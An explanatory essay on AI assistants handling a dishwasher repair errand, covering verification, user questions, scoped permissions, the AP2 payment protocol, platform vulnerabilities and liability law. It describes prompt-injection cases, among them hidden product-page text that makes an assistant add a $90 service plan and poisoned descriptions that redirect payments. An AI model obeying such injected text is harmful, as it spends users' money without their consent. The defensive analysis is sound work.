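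Other evidence suggests that models differ more than this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against lists of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. Whether that is close to independence depends on how often the models were wrong. If two independent checkers each err on 10% of items, both will be wrong on about 5% of the items that at least one gets wrong, so a 16% overlap would be about three times what chance would produce. If each errs on nearly 30% of items, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 16%.

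Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review by a different model catches more errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a stronger outside model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than the model that had written the material.

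A second model can therefore catch some mistakes, particularly if it is a strong one. For errands, though, the larger problem is not correlated errors but that a message can't prove an order exists. A retailer's agent can send the same "your order is confirmed" message whether or not the database holds an order. Even if two models made perfectly independent errors, reading the message would only let them agree on what it means. A hostile business could also aim a prompt injection at the checking model, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats to verification.

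When checking an order or a repair, getting new evidence matters more than using a model from a different company. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can improve on its own earlier work by looking up a source or recomputing a result to test a particular claim. The model that placed an order could check it well by opening the carrier's tracking page. A second model is worth adding when the evidence is already available and needs careful reading, for example to compare the part number in a photograph with the one on the order.

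### Asking the user, and reporting what is still uncertain

Some evidence can come only from the user, because only the user is in the kitchen. But each question takes their attention, and Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many verification requests start approving them without looking. A user who has confirmed six trivial steps of the pump order may well tap "yes" without checking when asked whether the part number matches.

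The rule for checks also applies to questions. The assistant should look up the order and the carrier's scan itself, and ask the user only about things that only the user can observe and that could still change what happens next. For the dishwasher, that means two or three questions in all. When the pump arrives, the assistant asks whether the number on it matches the one on the order. Before the technician leaves, it asks whether the machine drained at the end of a full cycle. A week later, it asks whether the machine is still draining.

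An assistant gets better evidence by asking the user specific questions than general ones. The user can answer "Is there water in the bottom of the machine?" by opening the door and looking. If the assistant asks "Did the repair go well?", a user who liked the technician may say yes to be polite.

The assistant's own reports need the same care. If the shop's agent reports that the order is placed and the assistant tells the user "your pump is ordered", it presents a claim as a fact. The user then can't tell that the order is unconfirmed, which they need to know when deciding whether to take Wednesday morning off.

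| What the assistant has | What it can report |
|---|---|
| A message from the retailer's agent | "The shop says the pump is ordered; I have not confirmed it." |
| The order in the retailer's system | "The order is in the shop's system, for delivery on Tuesday. It hasn't shipped yet." |
| The carrier's scan | "The carrier has the parcel. Please check the part number when it arrives." |
| A message from the repair firm's agent | "The shop says it is fixed; I have not confirmed it." |
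| The user's report of a full wash | "It works. I can't tell whether the old pump really had to be replaced." |

These sentences name the source of each claim and give no percentages. A figure like 0.93 depends on assumptions about an agent the assistant barely knows, and it would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The source is also more useful to someone deciding what to do. After reading "the shop says", the obvious next step is to look in the machine.

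A user who reads "not confirmed" under every message will soon ignore it. The assistant should therefore drop the warning as soon as it has good evidence, and it can leave out doubts that wouldn't change anyone's plans. If the unconfirmed step could cost the user $60, the report should also include when the assistant will check again and the deadline for moving the visit: "The shop says the pump has shipped, but the carrier has no record of it. I'll look again at 9 on Tuesday. You can move the technician's visit for free until noon."

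## Authority and responsibility: what the assistant may agree to and who answers for a failure

If the assistant checks again at 9 on Tuesday and still finds no carrier scan, it could move the technician's visit with one message. Being able to send the message doesn't mean the user has allowed it, and it doesn't determine who pays the $60 if the message goes out after noon. The power to act is what the systems around the assistant let it do, permission is what the user has agreed to, and liability is the duty to bear the loss when something goes wrong.

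An assistant with access to a store account and a saved card can buy anything in the store, even if the user has permitted only one pump for up to $85. If it buys a $95 pump, the retailer can't see that the assistant exceeded the user's limit, and the user may well owe the $95. Since the assistant has no money, a court has to look for a person or company behind it to pay.

### Permissions that narrow and expire

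A user can limit the damage by giving the assistant only the power to do what the user has permitted. For the pump, the user could provide a payment credential that works once, at one retailer, for up to $85, and expires on Friday night, when it is too late for a Tuesday delivery. Without an expiry date, an assistant that returned to an old task could still buy the pump in March. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard each issue limited credentials for agents, but each company ties them to its own network.

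Permissions should also shrink each time one agent hands work to another. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent's scope as four sets: the resources it may touch (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may see (D), and the combinations of actions it must not take (X). When an agent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose role allows scope 2, the receiving agent gets

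(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The assistant may do only what both scopes allow, and it must follow the prohibitions in both. Each assistant in the chain can lower the spending limit but not raise it, and money already spent counts against the limit. Here is one way to divide the dishwasher errand.

| Agent | What it may do | Most it may charge the user | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
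| Coordinating assistant | Buy one pump and book one repair | $220 in total | Friday after the repair |
| Repair firm's agent | Book one visit and charge for it | $120 | Wednesday evening |
| Subcontractor's agent | Send a technician at the booked time | Nothing | Wednesday noon |

If someone takes over the subcontractor's agent, the user may lose a morning but no money. The attacker could spend whatever remained of the $220 if that agent held a copy of the assistant's own permission.

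The forbidden combinations cover actions that are harmless alone but can be harmful together. Muruaga's example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email, and so can leak the documents. In an errand, an assistant allowed to read the user's calendar and message a repair firm could reveal that the house will be empty for two weeks.

Muruaga tested these checks by inserting an attacker's action into simulated tasks, as if the model had already complied. Data theft on one benchmark fell from 75–100% to zero, and manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents also did worse at their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the setting. Muruaga acknowledges that the checks can't tell whether a single permitted action is the right one. For example, they could stop an assistant from buying two pumps, but not from buying the wrong pump.

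### The confused deputy

An agent with a valid permission may use it for the wrong party. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named this the confused deputy problem in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a company billing file that its users weren't allowed to change. When a user told it to save output under that file's name, it overwrote the billing data.

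Suppose that, in the pump order, the user has permitted the assistant to spend up to $220 on the dishwasher. Hidden text on the retailer's product page instructs any AI reading it to add a $90 service plan, and the assistant does so. The purchase passes every check because the card is genuine, the assistant is the user's own, and the $175 total is within the limit. But it leaves only $45 for a repair that costs $120. Permission to buy only one pump, for no more than $85, would have blocked the purchase.

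A business agent can also be the deputy. The retailer's agent may have access to every customer's order, and a stranger's assistant could try to get it to change the address on this order.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares how four common tools for building agents deal with this and three related threats. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen put no limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its permissions or pass on to others. MCP's authorisation rules did better, with short-lived credentials that work on only one server, but they don't narrow permissions at each handoff. The researchers ran attacks only on LangGraph. They judged CrewAI and AutoGen from their code and MCP from its specification. None of these tools is presented as an access-control system, and developers can add one.

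Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for VotalAI, a company that sells controls of this kind, built such an addition, a program outside the model that checks every action. In simulations, it limited a compromised sub-agent to 1.5 actions on average, instead of all 8,100. The design depends on routing every action through one checkpoint, which a company can do with its own agents but a user can't impose on a repair firm. Payment is one of the few places where a user's limit can hold across companies.

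### The pump order under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) includes the user's limits in the payment. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, is taking over its standardisation. AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

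AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once it names one final purchase. A user who is present can approve the final cart. If the user is at work, the pump order would go as follows.

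1. The assistant drafts the limits: one pump with a given part number, from this retailer, on this card, for at most $85.
2. The user reads the limits on a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls instead of a language model, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. This creates two open mandates. They name the assistant's own cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
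3. The assistant fills a cart. The retailer signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The assistant signs closed mandates for that cart. Each includes a hash of the retailer's record, so any later change to the price would show.
5. The user's wallet checks the payment mandate against the limits and releases a payment token. The retailer checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
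6. The retailer returns a signed checkout receipt with an order number or an error, and the processor returns a payment receipt.

The documentation recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. If the retailer can't tell whether the cart meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts match. These records can then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. If the retailer charges $95 for a cart it signed at $85, the signed cart contradicts the charge. The records also protect sellers, since a customer who denies having ordered the pump will have to explain the mandate. According to the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the checkout mandate protects the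 business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves it to others to decide how to run a dispute, how long to keep the records, and how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

### What a mandate can't settle

Suppose the retailer has run out of the maker's pump and offers the $79 "compatible" one with the wrong connector. Under AP2, an open checkout mandate lists the identifiers of acceptable items. If the list contains only the maker's pump, the retailer has to reject the order. If the assistant added the substitute to the list and the user approved it, the order goes through and every signature is valid.

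The mandate then proves only that the user approved a list with the substitute on it, not that the user knew about the connector or would have wanted the pump after hearing of it. The assistant drafted the list, so the user can sign one that reflects the assistant's misunderstanding. A user who taps "approve" on two part numbers has no obvious reason to suspect that one won't fit.

AP2 also has no limit for the date of delivery, which is the most important condition in the errand. The limits it defines cover merchants, items, amounts, payment methods and the date of payment. Anyone can define a new type of limit, but software that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet. Adding "deliver by Tuesday" could therefore block a sale at a retailer that would have delivered on Monday.

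Even the $85 limit could be misread. The documentation defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. If the assistant wrote 8500 and another company's software read that as dollars, the limit would become $8,500.

### Flaws in the platforms themselves

Signed limits protect the user only if the software checks them properly. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, reports 33 vulnerabilities: 11 in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building agents; and 14 in the reference code for AP2. One of the CoralOS vulnerabilities is a chain of three others. Broadly, the software accepted directory entries or payment addresses without verifying their source, exposed credentials, recorded payments too late, or failed to check whether a caller was authorized to make a request.

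Louck calls these flaws structural because they can be exploited whichever model the agent runs. No model can fix a server that accepts the same payment token twice. A better model does help against a poisoned description containing instructions to redirect a payment. Several cheap models complied in 99 to 100% of trials, while the two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did.

Louck established most of the CoralOS findings by attacking running software, but only one Fetch.ai finding and one AP2 finding that way. The rest came from analysing code. AP2's reference code is a sample for developers, so its 14 flaws don't show how many exist in real shops. But three of the flaws come from the specification, so a developer who follows it faithfully could reproduce them.

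In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of four protocols, including AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would break a stated requirement. Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. Many violations arose only when valid steps combined to produce a wrong outcome, such as through retries or several sessions running at once. They backed ten of their findings with working code or similar demonstrations, so most of the 40 are gaps in the rules rather than demonstrated thefts.

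### When no reply comes

Even without an attacker, an assistant that resends an order after a dropped connection can buy a second pump, because it can't tell whether the request never arrived, the reply got lost, or the retailer's server is still processing the order. If the first order went through in half of such cases, and the user can't return a spare pump, simply resending the order wastes $42.50 on average.

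The standard way to prevent duplicate orders is an idempotency key, a unique label for the request. The assistant generates the key and stores it before sending the order. If no reply comes, it resends the order with the same key. A server that has already handled that key returns the original result instead of creating a second order. Jiang and colleagues note that the Agentic Commerce Protocol supports idempotency keys.

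The method fails if the assistant generates a new key for each attempt, so it is better to have ordinary code handle the keys. It also fails if the server checks the key and records it in two separate steps. Louck measured a similar fault with payment tokens. When two server processes handled the same token with a gap of 0.1 milliseconds between checking and recording, they spent it twice in 30% of trials. With a gap of 2 milliseconds, this rose to 57%.

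An assistant usually can't send such a key through a website or over the telephone, so it has to check whether the first order went through before it retries. It can look at the order history, the user's email and any pending card charge. If it finds nothing after ten seconds, the retailer may still be processing the order. The assistant should wait as long as the retailer normally takes, check again, and place a new order only if it still finds nothing.

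AP2 adds a stricter rule that an assistant must not present another open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the previous one. This prevents two purchases, but it also stops the assistant from turning to another retailer if the reply is lost. A short expiry helps because the retailer shouldn't accept the mandate after it expires, but the assistant still has to find out whether the retailer accepted it before then.

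### Undoing the rest of the errand

Suppose the assistant learns on Tuesday morning that the pump won't arrive until Thursday. The Wednesday visit has to change because it depends on the pump, but the pump order can stay as it is. A reasonable sequence follows.

1. Look for another pump that can arrive by Tuesday evening, without ordering it yet.
2. If there is none, ask the repair firm for a visit on Friday.
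3. Check that the firm's booking system has the new date and no longer has the old one.
4. Keep the pump order if it still suits the new date. Otherwise cancel it and confirm the refund.

An assistant that cancelled everything at the first sign of trouble would lose a pump the user still needs, and cancelling the visit before asking about Friday might leave the user without a technician for weeks. A cancellation can also fail even though the firm's agent reports success, so it needs the same evidence as a booking.

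It helps to put the steps that are easiest to undo first. The visit can be rescheduled at no charge until Tuesday noon, so the assistant can reserve it before buying anything. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" around irreversible tasks. In an errand, this could mean that the assistant stops to ask the user before, for instance, accepting a non-refundable repair or letting a technician cut into a kitchen cabinet.

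Stopping is also risky, because the user may be in a meeting until one o'clock while the free period ends at noon. The assistant can plan for a foreseeable delay by asking on Monday evening, "If the pump hasn't shipped by 9 tomorrow, may I move the visit?" If the user agrees, the assistant may move the visit only for that reason.

### Handing the call to a person

Another way to recover is to pass the task to a human. Meta tried this with Muse after some businesses refused to talk to an AI caller. KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a feature that let Muse hand a request to a contractor, who made the call. Meta enabled it for half of its employees. A Meta vice president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, but she didn't give the rate for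 AI calls.

The contractors also added another party to the chain of delegation. Employees objected that people in call centres might see sensitive information, and one reported that a transcript showed a contractor making a racist reference. The vice president admitted that starting without proper disclosure had been "a miss", and Meta withdrew the feature for the time being. A user who lets software phone an insurer hasn't necessarily agreed to let a stranger do it. The assistant should ask before handing the call to a person, and give that person only the details the call requires.

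### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the repair firm's agent mistakenly quotes $120 for a visit that the firm then bills at $180. The best-known ruling on a similar mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow such claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal disagreed, found the airline negligent, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

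The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the repair quote well. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. But an assistant can compare a quote with a published price list in seconds, so a firm could argue that relying on the quote alone was careless.

American contract law supports the same conclusion. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The $120 quote is therefore probably binding once the assistant accepts it. A quote of $1.20 probably isn't, because buyers usually can't enforce a price they have reason to know is a mistake. Courts haven't settled whether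 an assistant's ability to spot the mistake counts as the user's knowledge.

The user is in a weaker position if the assistant misreads a correct message. Suppose the retailer's listing excludes the user's dishwasher model and the assistant orders the pump anyway. The retailer did nothing wrong, and the rules that bind the repair firm to its agent's quote also tend to bind the user to the order. The state act lets individuals undo the effect of some errors they make when dealing with a seller's software, but only if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. A checkout with a review page gives them that chance. It is also unclear whether the provision covers an error by the user's own software.

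In practice, the retailer's return policy matters more than either law. The user would have to seek the $60 call-out fee from the assistant's provider. The outcome would depend on the provider's terms of service and on how courts apply negligence and product liability to assistants, which they have hardly begun to do.

Both agents can also behave reasonably and still misunderstand each other, as when they read "until Friday" in different time zones and the assistant cancels the visit two hours late. A similar problem arose in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), in which two merchants agreed on cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but each meant a different ship of that name, one sailing from Bombay in October and the other in December. The court didn't hold the buyer to the purchase. American courts can likewise find that there was no agreement if neither side had reason to know what the other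 meant. They can also interpret an unclear term against the business that wrote it, which would favour the user here.

Mandates help more with some of these mistakes than with others. If the seller overcharges the user, the price the seller signed is strong evidence for the user. If the assistant chose the wrong part, the mandate is evidence against the user, who approved it. The mandate may not include cancellation terms, because AP2 doesn't specify what the seller's record of the cart must contain.

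### Getting the money back through the card

Nobody is likely to sue over $60, so the card issuer often makes the final decision. US federal law lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, generally by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. The issuer may then take the payment back from the merchant through a chargeback, under the card network's rules.

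This works well for a pump that never arrives or a $95 charge for an $85 order, but badly for a pump that the assistant chose by mistake, since the retailer delivered what it had agreed to. Federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a user who gave the assistant access to the card may have trouble calling its purchase unauthorised. A complaint about the quality of a repair that the user accepted is harder still, because the issuer can't inspect the dishwasher.

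### Who should bear the loss

The first argument for holding the business responsible is that it controls the agent. It chose the agent's model and instructions, and can make the agent look up a price before quoting one. If the business could disown its agent's mistakes, it would profit from low quotes that it never had to honour. The main objection is that customers can provoke mistakes. In 2023 a visitor got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in California to agree to sell a new SUV for one dollar. A rule that held businesses to every such statement would reward manipulation, and small firms might stop using agents.

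The assistant's provider has a different advantage. Because it handles errands for millions of users, it can find and correct recurring errors and spread the cost of losses. If an assistant orders the wrong part once in 100 purchases and each mistake loses $60 on average, covering the losses would cost 60 cents per purchase. But a provider that had to pay for mistakes might ask for confirmation at every step or refuse to arrange repairs. It would also have to cover losses caused by instructions too vague for anyone to follow.

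Users set the limits and get the benefit, and only they know whether a substitute would be acceptable. Bearing some of the loss gives them a reason to read what they approve. But they can't inspect the model, and they usually haven't seen the messages it misread. A user who has to reread every listing to be safe gains little from using an assistant.

On balance, the business should answer for what its agent states, except for obvious errors, and the provider should answer when the assistant misreads a clear message. Users should bear the losses from choices they understood when they approved them. When both agents were reasonable, the cost should fall on whoever wrote the unclear term. That will usually be the business, which could have given a date, a time and a time zone.

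Any such rule depends on finding out who made the mistake. Mandates and receipts record what the assistant bought, but not what it read beforehand or why it chose that part. The provider holds that information in the assistant's log, which would count against the provider if the assistant had misread the listing. Users would therefore need a right to copies of the log and the messages the business sent.
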